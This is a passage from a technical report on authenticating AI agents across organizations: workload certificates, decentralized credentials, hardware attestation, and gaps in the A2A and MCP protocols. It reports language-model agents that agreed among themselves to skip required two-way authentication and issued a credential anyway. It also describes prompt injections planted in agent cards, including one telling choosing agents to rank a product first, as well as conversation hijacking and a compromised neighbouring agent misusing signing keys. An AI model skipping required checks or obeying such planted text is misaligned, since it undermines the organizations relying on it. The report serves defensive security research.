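3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of that connection, and learns its user account, its program file or its container image.
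4. The helper compares these with entries that administrators registered earlier, such as "a process from this image under this account is purchasing/buyer-agent".
5. If an entry matches, the server signs a certificate that ties the name to a new key pair, and the helper passes both to the buyer agent.

The certificate contains a name and a key, but nothing about the user, the model or what the agent may do. The receiving program verifies the signature against the company's root keys, then looks the name up in its own access rules. Administrators revoke certificates mostly by letting them expire. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, so after an administrator deletes an agent's entry, its current certificate expires within the hour. A thief who copied the key can use it for at most that long. King and colleagues likewise recommend credentials that last hours or days instead of months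 or years.

Two companies can exchange root keys and then verify each other's names, but the law firm would rely on the company's administrators to have registered the right program, and they also decide what the name "purchasing/buyer-agent" means. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is extending the approach to requests that cross several systems. Its drafts add a signed token that ties a workload's name to its key, and a fresh proof for each request, so that the workload's identity can still be verified when a gateway ends the TLS connection.

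The operating system can only distinguish processes, so if the buyer agent and the mail agent share a process, the helper gives them the same certificate.

### Credentials that travel between companies

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without anyone's permission. It points to a DID document, a public file that lists the owner's current public keys. The file is often kept on a distributed ledger, where many parties can read it but only the owner can update it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardized the format in 2022. Because anyone can create a DID in a moment, proof that an agent controls one shows only that it is the same party that used the DID before.

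A verifiable credential is a signed statement from an issuer about a decentralized identifier (DID), for example that this agent reviews contracts for this law firm. The agent keeps the credential and presents it when needed. The buyer agent's code sends a nonce, and the reviewer agent signs the nonce together with the credential. The code fetches both DID documents, checks the agent's signature and then the issuer's, and confirms that the credential hasn't expired. It must also check whether the issuer is a good source for this claim. A bar association can credibly certify that a firm practises law, but it is a poor source on whether the firm's agent is secure.

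Under this design, an agent can replace its keys and keep its credentials, because a credential names a DID instead of a key, as a certificate does. With certificates, a new key needs a new certificate. To withdraw a credential, the issuer can use a W3C status list, which has one bit per credential and is at least 131,072 bits (16 kilobytes) long before compression. The buyer agent's code downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent the code is checking.

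Zhenhua Zou's group at the DeepKernel Lab put an earlier agent protocol on a blockchain but dropped the blockchain from their next design because transactions were slow and carried fees, and every participant had to share one ledger. Another protocol, ANP, keeps its DID documents on ordinary web servers. This is much simpler, but whoever controls the server also controls the keys, so the scheme depends on domain names again.

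### When language models run the login themselves

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a login of this kind and let the language models run it. Their prototype had two security domains, representing two organizations, with two agents in each. They built one domain with LangChain and the other with AutoGen, both software kits for making agents. One agent in each domain only issued credentials.

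A newly deployed agent started with a basic credential that identified it as an agent of its domain and little else. It presented this credential to the issuing agent, which presented its own credentials in return. If each accepted the other's credentials, the issuing agent gave the new agent a richer one. Agents from the two domains then used their richer credentials to authenticate each other over A2A.

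Ordinary code did all the signing and verifying, but the order of the steps was written in plain English in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The model decided which tool to call, what to pass to it and whether the result was good enough to continue.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each, with 100 runs per model inside each domain and 10 across domains, more than 800 runs in all. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in the AutoGen domain and across domains, but few in the LangChain domain, although the prompts were almost identical. Part of the gap came from how the kits attached the tools. Some agents asked again for data they already had, and others authenticated successfully and then waited indefinitely for more. The models also had to copy credentials, and they sometimes dropped a field or misspelled an attribute, which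 broke the signature. Waiting for the models took nearly all the time, while ledger lookups and running the code took less than 1%.

These failures wasted time and money but did no harm, because the code that checked the signatures rejected the damaged credentials. One run failed more seriously. An agent failed to authenticate, but both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuing agent handed over the credential even though the system prompt required authentication in both directions. No signature check could catch this, because the models had skipped the check.

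This happened in only one of more than 800 runs, but all the agents were honest. An attacker would deliberately try to produce that conversation, and could try as often as they liked. Agents also sometimes encouraged the other side to try again after a faulty reply, though nobody had told them to, and this would help an impostor. The models are old by now, and newer ones would probably follow the steps much more reliably, but the other party could still try to talk them out of requiring authentication. If code enforces the requirement, no message can change it, and the function that issues credentials doesn't run unless the peer has authenticated.

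Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that their results depend heavily on their implementation, and they don't conclude that models can never run such procedures. They plan to move the exchange of credentials into code. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share under a privacy policy, and interpret claims written in ordinary language. Interpreting those claims is risky because free text in a credential gives attackers another place to put a prompt injection.

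They also leave open who should count as a trustworthy issuer, and under what law. The European Union's eIDAS regulation already provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies, and they suggest adapting it to agents that act for those people and companies.

### Evidence about the software itself

Everything described so far depends on someone vouching for the agent. Attestation replaces some of that vouching with measurement. In RFC 9334, which the IETF published in 2023, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result.

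Suppose the law firm runs the reviewer agent in a protected environment, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. When the environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the code in it. The buyer agent's code sends a nonce, and the processor signs the hash and the nonce with a key that the manufacturer certified. A verifier then compares the hash with the software publisher's list of approved values. The manufacturer therefore vouches for the chip and the publisher vouches for the code, so nobody has to take the law firm's word for either. The publisher can withdraw approval of a faulty version by removing its hash from the list, and the manufacturer can revoke the keys of chips that turn out to be vulnerable.

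The nonce proves that the evidence is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. An attacker could run a tampered reviewer agent on one server and a clean copy on another. When the buyer agent connects to the tampered one and sends a nonce, the tampered server passes it to the clean server, gets genuine evidence back and forwards that evidence to the buyer. This is a relay, like Lowe's attack, and Bryan Parno described it in 2008 as the cuckoo attack.

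To prevent it, the code in the protected environment creates the key pair for the TLS connection and has the processor include a hash of the public key in the evidence:

$$\text{evidence} = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{chip}},\ H(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce},\ H(k_{\text{TLS}})\big)$$

The buyer agent's code then checks that the key in the evidence is the key that signed the handshake. The tampered server can forward the clean server's evidence, but it doesn't have the clean server's private key, so it can't complete the handshake under that key. The check works only if the private key never leaves the protected environment.

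Attestation also assumes that the chip keeps its own key secret. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract attestation keys from Intel processors and forge evidence. The attacker needs physical access to the server. A cloud customer may be fairly comfortable with that. It is a bigger problem between companies, because the law firm, or whoever hosts its servers, has physical access, and the evidence is meant to make trusting them unnecessary.

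Even with better chips, the hash covers only the code that the processor loaded, and perhaps the standing instructions, but an agent's behaviour also depends on everything it has read since. An agent that read a malicious email a minute ago still has the same hash. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent's own machine can't measure it. The agent can report which model it requested, but evidence of which model actually ran has to come from the provider.

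### One card for the developer, the code and the operator

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that each existing credential covers only one aspect of an agent. A TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name, and a SPIFFE certificate ties one to a running workload, but neither shows who wrote the agent or what code it runs. The paper's Agent Identity Card covers the developer, the code package, the operator and the context of deployment. Each part has its own signature, and another signature covers the combination. An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems therefore can't pass the agent off as another developer's work or swap in different code under the same card.

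Before two agents work together, the one looking for help checks what the other claims it can do. In A2A, these claims are in the agent card, which the owner writes and may sign. In InterSAGE, every skill and tool comes with a verifiable credential from its distributor or provider, issued to the agent's DID so that another agent can't reuse it. The checking agent also confirms that the skill needs no permission beyond the other agent's signed limit.

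The agents then authenticate by mutual attestation, so each has to prove what it is to the other. Zou and colleagues contrast this with OAuth, which assumes a human who authorizes an application. Permissions come next, and they can only shrink on the way from developer to running agent:

$$S_{\text{runtime}} \subseteq S_{\text{operator}} \subseteq S_{\text{developer}}$$

If the developer signed a limit that excludes payments, a later mistake in the law firm's settings can't let the agent make payments. Khan and Syed's scheme has a similar rule for delegated tasks. InterSAGE adds a separate check against the company's policy, and an error in that policy can't weaken the cryptographic check.

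InterSAGE is a positioning paper that leaves proofs and performance tests for later publications, so its security claims are not yet established. The card also doesn't help if the attacker uses the genuine agent. Someone who takes control of the law firm's deployment may be unable to claim another developer's name, but may not need to, because the buyer agent is looking for the real one. Signed skills have a similar limit. Zou and colleagues mention a supply-chain attack that involved more than 824 malicious agent skills. A signature would identify who distributed such a skill, which helps with cleanup, but a careless distributor can still sign a malicious skill.

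### Negotiating what two agents may do

*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) covers what happens after two agents have found and authenticated each other. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF. It has one author, is not a standard, and expired on 30 November 2026.

Each agent publishes three signed documents. The capability manifest lists what it is willing to do, within what limits, and what it refuses to do. The delegation chain traces its authority back to a person or organization. The provenance attestation describes how someone built the software, which model it uses and where it runs, although all three parts are optional. The handshake then takes four signed messages:

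1. **Hello.** The buyer agent sends links to its documents with a hash of each, the capabilities it wants, a duration, a stated purpose and a nonce.
2. **Offer.** The reviewer agent's side verifies the documents, works out what both agents allow, and replies with that and its own documents.
3. **Accept.** The buyer agent confirms the terms. It can make a counter-proposal instead, at most twice.
4. **Receipt.** The reviewer agent signs a record with both names, the agreed terms and hashes of all six documents. Both sides countersign it and may publish it in a log that anyone can audit.

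The heart of the draft is the calculation in the second message. Somoza's worked example has one agent asking another for a capability called "data-read":

| | Requested | Offered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, list, search | read, list | read, list |
| Data | public and internal | public | public |
| Requests per minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Where the data may be | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU |
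| Effects | read only | read only | read only |
| Calls to outside services | listed ones only | forbidden | forbidden |
| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The result keeps the list items that appear on both sides, the smaller of two numbers, and the stricter of two restrictions. All preconditions from both sides apply, such as human approval required by one and TLS 1.3 required by the other. In this example the result equals the offer because the responding agent was at least as strict on every line. If the requesting agent had set a limit of $0.20, the agreed maximum would be $0.20 and the rest would stay the same.

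The whole capability is excluded if either side has refused it, if the two agents have no action or data in common, or if they define "data-read" differently. Each entry includes a hash of the file that defines the term, and the hashes must match. This may cause many negotiations to fail between companies whose definitions are nearly the same, but it prevents two agents from agreeing on a word they define differently.

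Ordinary code can do all of this, and both sides get the same answer. That is much better than having two models discuss what seems reasonable, as the authentication prototype showed. But the draft doesn't enforce the result. If an agent agrees to read only and then changes a file, its signed promise is useful in a dispute but doesn't prevent the change, so the company still needs access controls on the file.

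Parts of the draft are also unfinished. Each link in a delegation chain must grant a subset of the permissions in the link above it. But in the sample chain, a department with permission to deploy agents and to delegate gives its agent permission to read data, summarize and translate. A program that applied the rule literally would reject this example, because the agent's permissions aren't among the department's. Checking for revocation is optional, and the sample link to the agent lasts three months, so a partner that skips the check could keep accepting the agent for up to three months after the department withdrew its authority.

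In the sample messages, neither the hello nor the accept contains the responder's name, so a dishonest responder could try to forward them to somebody else, as the supplier's agent did in Lowe's attack. The receipt is the first message that contains both names, so the buyer agent's code should check the responder's name in it against the one it expected, and send nothing confidential before that. The draft also requires Ed25519 signatures, which Valsorda suspects are weaker than people thought, and only recommends the post-quantum ML-DSA.

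### The privacy objection

Standards bodies are still working out the questions. NIST's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of them and now takes comments without a deadline (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST warned about shared credentials in August and published a follow-up post in October (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). These are blog posts about design, and companies don't have to follow them.

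Agent identity came up at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in an exploratory session called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. Flanagan, who works on digital identity and attended the meeting, asked afterward why anyone wants to identify agents. Liability seems to her the best reason, because if an agent overspends or leaks a document, someone has to work out who gave it what authority. But she doubts that every party to a transaction needs all of those details, and she worries about the people behind the agents.

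Flanagan worries that services could link a person's activities across different parts of life. Web tracking records show which pages someone visited, but a request from an agent can also include the person's reasons. In her example, someone asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs the dates and perhaps the medical requirement. If the agent carries a stable identifier and a full record of its instructions, several companies could piece together the rest.

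The objection is a serious one for the designs above. An identifier that stays the same when keys change makes an agent as easy to track as it is to hold accountable. A single DID on a public ledger would let every service that deals with an agent recognize it. Somoza's hello message has a field for the purpose of the request, and a published receipt shows which two agents dealt with each other and when. Even a company might object to that, since a supplier who saw that the buyer agent had hired a contract reviewer the night before a meeting would learn something about the negotiation.

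Much of this is avoidable. As Flanagan notes, an agent can prove that it is authorized to do something without revealing who authorized it. An agent could use a different DID with each service, and its operator could keep the record linking them and disclose it only in a dispute. The airline would then know that somebody is accountable for the booking, but it would depend on the operator to keep honest records and produce them when asked.

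## What do today's agent protocols check before passing context?

A2A and MCP can work with most of the credentials described above but require few of them. The developers who set up two agents therefore largely decide how much the agents verify before one sends the other a draft contract. The studies of A2A below all examine version 1.0.0, released on 12 March 2026.

### An A2A task from agent card to result

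The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2026) uses the usual vocabulary of internet standards. "Must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason, and "may" a free choice. Under those rules, the buyer agent's dealings with the reviewer agent would go like this:

| Step | Required | Optional, recommended or undefined |
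|---|---|---|
| The buyer agent fetches the law firm's agent card | The law firm publishes a card | Signing the card, and verifying the signature |
| It opens a connection | Encryption, in production systems | Checking the law firm's certificate |
| It logs in | The reviewer agent checks each request against the login rules in its own card | Having any login rules |
| It sends the draft | The reviewer agent checks the format, the protocol version and the caller's permissions | What those permissions are, and who owns a conversation |
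| The reviewer agent works and sends updates | It checks that the caller may see the task | Checking the address to which it sends notifications |
| It pauses to ask for permission | It explains what permission it needs | Which agent first asked, and how long the permission lasts |
| It returns its comments | The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected | Whether the comments are any good |

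Checking the server's certificate is recommended but not required. A client that encrypts its traffic but skips this check could be talking to an attacker who has intercepted the connection. Ordinary TLS software checks certificates by default, so this is probably more a gap in the protocol's text than a common failure.

The gap in checking the client is wider. The reviewer agent must enforce the login rules in its card, but the card doesn't have to contain any, so an agent that accepts tasks from anyone still complies with A2A. Mutual TLS is one of the schemes a card can list, alongside API keys and OAuth tokens. Developers can also add it underneath A2A, and certified's *Integrate with A2A* describes a tool that does this on every connection before the first A2A message.

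Signing a card and verifying its signature are both optional. In the agent-building kit AG2, for example, they are separate settings, and developers have to turn each one on. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that an attacker who substitutes a card could send the buyer agent's tasks to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

A signature prevents this only if the buyer agent's code already specifies whose key to accept. The signature names a key and can include a web address for downloading it. An Agentic AI Foundation guide describes verification software that fetches the key from that address. If the code accepts any address, an attacker can write a new card, sign it with a new key and supply that key's address, and the signature will be valid. A2A also lets developers keep their own store of trusted keys, which is much safer.

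If the card comes straight from the law firm's website, the site's TLS certificate already protects it in transit. A signature adds more when the card comes from a registry or a cache. It also helps if an attacker has broken into the web server but can't reach the signing key because the firm keeps it elsewhere.

### Text that arrives before anyone logs in

Some of the card is for ordinary code, such as the agent's address and the login schemes it accepts. The rest is prose for a language model. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that the client puts the agent's name, description and list of skills into its own model's context to decide which agent to call. A card's publisher can therefore attempt a prompt injection before the remote agent receives any task. A signature doesn't prevent this, because a publisher can sign a manipulative card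 too.

The buyer agent can avoid the problem with a known partner. The company has already chosen its law firm, so the agent's code can read the address and login scheme from the card without passing the prose to the model. The risk is greatest when an agent is choosing among unknown providers, because it has to compare what they write about themselves.

### MCP before and after July 2026

MCP changed its opening exchange in a revision dated 28 July 2026. Varshney (2026) measured both versions in *The Cost of Saying Hello*. In the older version, the client sends its protocol version, and the server returns its own version, its features and a session identifier. The client then confirms that it is ready and requests the list of tools. In the newer version, a single request returns the server's versions, features and instructions without creating a session, and a second returns the list of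 tools. The server can also specify how long the client should keep these responses, so a returning client can skip one or both requests. When Varshney wrote, nearly all deployed MCP software still used the older exchange.

The revision saves time, but neither exchange proves who anyone is, and Varshney completed both without logging in. MCP handles login separately, with OAuth tokens. According to Trent's *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (2026), each token should be valid for only one server, and the MCP specification treats forwarding a client's token unchanged to another service as bad practice. These rules are the partial defence against token relays described earlier.

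Tool lists have the same weakness as agent cards, since a model reads the descriptions to choose a tool. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to manipulate an agent card and judge that eight apply directly to MCP. An MCP server can also change its tool list during a session, so checking the list once at the start isn't enough. Under the new caching rules, a client may keep using its stored copy of a bad list after the server's owner has fixed the original.

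MCP checks versions more strictly than A2A. Varshney set up servers that reported supporting only an invented version of the protocol. Both MCP clients refused to continue, but the A2A client accepted a card that listed version 99.0.0 and completed its tasks. This follows A2A's design, in which the client states its version with each request and the server rejects versions it doesn't support. A wrong version number is a minor problem, but the buyer agent's developers shouldn't assume that the A2A software has checked anything in a card just because it accepted the card.

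### What remains when everyone follows the rules

Some of these gaps would close if everyone turned on the optional protections. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that would remain. They assumed that every party, including the attacker, follows all the requirements and recommendations and enables every optional safeguard. The attacker has a valid login and sends only messages that A2A allows, much like the supplier's agent in Lowe's attack. Any flaw found under these assumptions is in the specification itself, so every faithful implementation has it unless its developers add their own protection.

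The researchers first had language models turn the specification into 929 short formal statements, with one pass for definitions of data and another for rules of behaviour. Of these, 283 described states or changes of state, such as a task going from "working" to "waiting for permission". The models combined these 283 into a map with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for sensitive transitions without a permission check, and tried to refute each suspected flaw by finding a rule that would prevent it. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining candidates by hand.

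Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and the reviewers removed one duplicate and four that existing rules already prevent. That left eleven flaws among the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automated check, a precision of 73.3%. The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. That score implies a recall of 100%, but this can only refer to the candidates that the system proposed, so the number of flaws it missed is unknown.

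Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse without the map. All nine attacks it proposed in two runs failed the same checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited them. A full run of the new method costs about $41 in model fees, so the maintainers could afford to repeat it for every new version of A2A.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies its claims about its skills; a card can supply the key that verifies its own signature |
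| Starting a task | Nobody owns a conversation identifier |
| Carrying out the task | Live updates can continue after a client loses access; the pieces of a result lack an integrity check; a task can change between the permission check and its use; notifications can go to an unverified address |
| Pausing the task | Permission can grow beyond what the task needs; the user's identity disappears over several hops; agents can wait for each other in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

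### Conversations without owners

A2A groups related tasks under a conversation identifier called a `contextId`. The identifier is only a label, not the text a model reads, but an agent may load everything sent under it into its model's context.

Suppose the buyer agent and the reviewer agent have been discussing the draft under identifier X. Another client of the law firm logs in properly and sends a new task with identifier X and no task number. The server checks that a task number belongs to the conversation, but this task has none, so the server creates it. The model then answers with the buyer agent's earlier messages in its context, and the other client may learn what the company has already approved. The other client's messages also stay in the conversation and can distort the reviewer agent's next answer to the buyer agent.

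The attacker has to know the identifier. The identifiers in the specification's examples are long and look random, so guessing one is unrealistic. But A2A doesn't treat them as secrets, and they could easily appear in a log or in a message to a third agent.

It is debatable whether the specification allows this. Lotfi and colleagues read its access rules as covering only tasks. However, the rules open by requiring servers to limit which "tasks and other resources" each caller can reach, so a maintainer could reply that a server breaks this rule if it answers from somebody else's conversation. But the detailed requirements name only operations on tasks, and no rule assigns a conversation to anyone. The text is worth fixing because a careful developer could miss the problem.

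Under the proposed fix, the server records which client created each conversation and rejects messages from anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) reports that the A2A kit for Java can now control access to tasks user by user, and the fix would extend that control to whole conversations.

### Identity lost along the way

A2A verifies identity one connection at a time. Suppose an employee asks the buyer agent for a report on a supplier. The buyer agent delegates the job to an outside research agent that an attacker controls, and the research agent delegates part of it to an archive agent. The archive agent can identify only the research agent that called it. It pauses the task to request permission to open a database.

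The request travels back through the research agent and the buyer agent to the employee. No standard field records which agent first asked, or for whom. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the buyer agent and will probably approve it. The service that issues the credential has no more information about the request than the employee does.

If the credential then travels down the same chain, the research agent can keep a copy and use it later. The specification advises against this and recommends delivering credentials directly to the agent that needs them, or at least binding them to that agent so that nobody else can use them. The employee can't follow this advice without knowing which agent needs the credential. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that the specification deliberately leaves open what such a permission covers, how long it lasts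 and how to revoke it.

To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that travels with the task and names the original user and each agent in the chain. Every request for permission would have to include this token. The credential issued in response would be valid for one service and usable only with the requesting agent's private key. RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 already provide methods for tying a credential to a key in this way.

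Trent recommends a similar use of the same OAuth standard, token exchange. A gateway swaps the incoming token for a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for them. A service could then let finance staff read a file through one approved agent and refuse all other requests. Trent says that without such an exchange, the user's identity usually disappears after two hops, and the last service can identify only an agent's account. The drawback is the loss of privacy that worries Flanagan.

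### Skills that nobody has checked

Exploiting the third flaw requires no technical skill. An attacker publishes a card that offers expert review of supply contracts and signs it with a genuine key. The buyer agent finds the card, selects it based on the description, authenticates the attacker's agent and sends the draft. The attacker keeps the draft and returns invented comments. No step of the protocol fails, because the signature and the login are both genuine.

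Lotfi and colleagues propose letting a third party sign a statement about a particular skill of an agent. The statement would be tied to the agent's identity and key and would expire on a set date. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to verify the statement with a key from its own configuration, never one from the card. InterSAGE has a similar scheme, and both depend on how carefully the third party tests the skill.

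For these three flaws, the researchers also built small formal models of the protocol and had software search them for violations. The software found a violation in each model with A2A's existing protections and none after the researchers added the repair. They did not attack working agents, so the results show what the specification permits but not how many deployed systems are vulnerable. Some developers will have added ownership checks on their own.

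Lotfi and colleagues consider the first two flaws the most severe and reported them to A2A's maintainers along with the repairs. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with the researchers to address both in the specification. In the meantime, the law firm can protect its own conversations, but it can't solve the identity problem alone because every agent in a chain has to pass on the same kind of token.

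### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from the standard address on 36.1 million domains to find out what real cards contain. They got 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This method misses cards that companies keep in private registries or behind a login, so there are probably many more A2A agents than the 310 it found.

Two people labelled the cards independently, going only by the wording. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

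The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing copy includes an instruction to whoever is choosing among such agents to put Einstein first. This is closer to pushy advertising than to theft, but it works like any other prompt injection. On this evidence, attacks through public cards are still rare. That may be because few agents with access to money or confidential files read public cards yet, in which case the low number is only mildly reassuring.

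SECCARD, a screening system built by the same team, examines a card before the client's main model reads it. Ordinary code first checks that the required fields are present, then looks for warning signs such as disguised characters, odd web addresses and exaggerated claims. A separate language model then judges the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can at worst cause a wrong verdict.

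Nine models were compared as judges in three tests. The first used the 310 real cards, the second used 60 benign cards with 600 attacks planted in them one at a time, and the third used 260 hostile cards written by a language model. In the last two tests, a model got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious.

| Judge | Real cards: bad ones caught | Real cards: benign ones flagged | Planted attacks caught | Benign originals flagged | Synthetic attacks caught |
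|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
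| Phi-4 (14B) | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5's result on the planted attacks is impressive, but its 1.7% false-alarm rate there reflects just one card out of 60. The rate on the real cards is a better guide. There, it flagged 25 of the 28 cards that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, along with 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, and an employee who had to review that many would soon start approving them without reading.

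Detection depends heavily on which model is the judge. With the same instructions, the best model caught 92.3% of the attacks on the synthetic cards and the worst caught 25.8%. The three small models, which a company could run on its own hardware, were the three worst. Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each caught only 17% of the synthetic cards written to improve their own ranking, the trick that Einstein's publisher used.

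These tests probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. None of the planted attacks adapted to the judge, whereas a real attacker could run the same model and reword a card until it passed. The judge also reads only the first six kilobytes of text. More than 95% of the real cards fit within that limit, but an attacker can write a longer one, and unless the client cuts the card at the same point, its model might read text the judge never checked. SECCARD's rules look for unusually long descriptions, which should catch some of these cards. Checking a card's wording also doesn't establish that the agent behind it is honest.

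### Is verification too slow?

One objection to this checking is that agents have many short exchanges, and a delay before each one would slow them down too much. Varshney timed the A2A and MCP handshakes using the protocols' official software, stopping when the client knew that the other side could do the job. The test agents' only skill was repeating their input. Varshney simulated a network on which a message and its reply together take 50 milliseconds (ms), and took the median of 50 runs.

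| Protocol | Round trips | First contact | Repeat contact | Tokens per skill or tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP before July 2026 | 3 | 230 ms | 230 ms | 78 |
| MCP after July 2026 | 2 | 122 ms | 64 ms, or 7 ms with full caching | 78 |
| A2A | 1 | 61 ms | 2 ms | 24 |

Almost all of the time is spent waiting for the network, so the number of round trips largely determines how long the process takes. The token counts matter when a model reads the other side's self-description. The description of an MCP server with 200 tools would take up 15,618 tokens, about 8% of a 200,000-token context window, before the model had read its own task. An A2A card with 200 skills would take up 4,891 tokens. Reading these descriptions costs money and also puts a lot of text from an unknown party into the model's context.

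None of these handshakes authenticated anyone. The timings also leave out the network connection and the TLS handshake underneath, but Varshney measured the parts from which to estimate them. On a single machine, a full TLS 1.3 handshake took 1.88 ms of computing. On a real network it also needs one round trip, and opening the connection needs another. For a first contact over A2A with an ordinary server certificate, that gives roughly

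$$50 + (50 + 2) + 61 = 163 \text{ ms}.$$

Mutual authentication adds no round trip, because the client sends its certificate and signature with a message it has to send anyway, just before its first request. It does add one more signature and one more certificate to check. Even if this takes as much computing as the whole handshake that Varshney measured, the total rises only to about 165 ms. A2A requires encryption in production anyway, so identifying the caller adds only around 2 ms.

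A cautious setup takes longer. The buyer agent could wait for the reviewer agent to confirm that it accepted the certificate, which would add a round trip, and large post-quantum signatures might add another. The total would then be about 265 ms. By the same calculation, the older MCP handshake over ordinary TLS takes at least 330 ms, even without a client certificate, and developers have tolerated that delay since MCP came out.

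Language models are much slower than any of this. The fastest judge in the SECCARD tests took 1.1 seconds to read one card, and GPT-5.5 took about 4.4 seconds. The login prototype that Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built also spent nearly all its time waiting for models. The objection that mutual TLS is too slow therefore fails for any agent that calls a model before it acts.

The objection about delay is stronger for the slower checks. An agent comparing a hundred unfamiliar agents would need more than seven minutes to screen their cards one after another with GPT-5.5, though it could screen many at once and keep the verdicts until a card changes. OAuth logins add round trips that Varshney didn't measure, as would fetching attestation evidence or checking whether an issuer has revoked a credential. Agents that work together regularly can keep a connection open, which spreads the delay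 over many tasks. The work of issuing, renewing and revoking certificates for every agent probably discourages authentication more than the milliseconds of delay do.

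## Why should agents that share a runtime not be assumed friendly?

A full TLS handshake on a single machine takes about 2 ms, so the company could easily have the buyer agent and the mail agent authenticate each other too. But this would provide little assurance while both run in one process, because an attacker who can run code as the mail agent can also use the buyer agent's private key.

### What a signature proves when two agents can use the key

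A signature identifies the buyer agent only if nobody else could have used its key. Suppose the law firm receives a signature $s$ and wants to know whether the buyer agent or the mail agent produced it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{buyer} \mid s)}{P(\text{mail} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{buyer})}{P(s \mid \text{mail})} \times \frac{P(\text{buyer})}{P(\text{mail})}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before the signature arrived. If only the buyer agent can use the key, $P(s \mid \text{mail})$ is practically zero and the signature shows that the buyer agent signed. If both agents can use it equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged. Fresh nonces and longer keys don't help, because the mail agent can use the same key to sign a fresh nonce.

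The mail agent doesn't have to read the key to use it. Many companies keep private keys in a separate signing service, or in a chip that signs data but never releases the key. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as InterSAGE, proposes this for agents. A separate program holds the key, and the agents can only request signatures. An attacker then can't copy the key to another machine, or keep using it after the company shuts down the mail agent. Before the shutdown, though, the mail agent can get a genuine signature on any data if the service signs for any code in the buyer agent's process, so the service has to know which agent is making each request.

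Workload identity has the same problem, because SPIRE's helper can distinguish processes but not agents within the same process. If the mail agent and the buyer agent both run in process 4121, the mail agent's code can request and receive a certificate for "purchasing/buyer-agent".

Moving the agents into separate processes may not be enough either. If administrators registered the buyer agent's name to an account and a program file, and that file is the Python interpreter, every Python agent running under that account gets the same name. The law firm's logs then record all the agents' actions under the buyer agent's name, and revoking its certificate cuts off the other agents too.

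### Five degrees of sharing

What an attacker can do with a prompt injection depends on the mail agent's tools. If those tools only list and label emails, the attacker can't read anyone's key. If one of them runs commands or code, the attacker can do whatever the operating system lets that code do. General-purpose agents usually have such a tool, so the table describes a mail agent that has one.

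| What the agents share | What a compromised neighbour can read | What it can change | What it can request | Does a handshake help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Everything in memory, including keys and the other agent's context | The other agent's code, instructions and security checks | Any tool call or signature | No |
| One operating-system user | The account's files, including saved keys and settings | Programs, settings and saved notes | Signatures from any service that goes by account | Only if the key is out of the account's reach |
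| One container or pod | The container's files, or folders that the pod's containers share | The same files and folders | Anything open to that container's or pod's identity | Between containers with separate keys |
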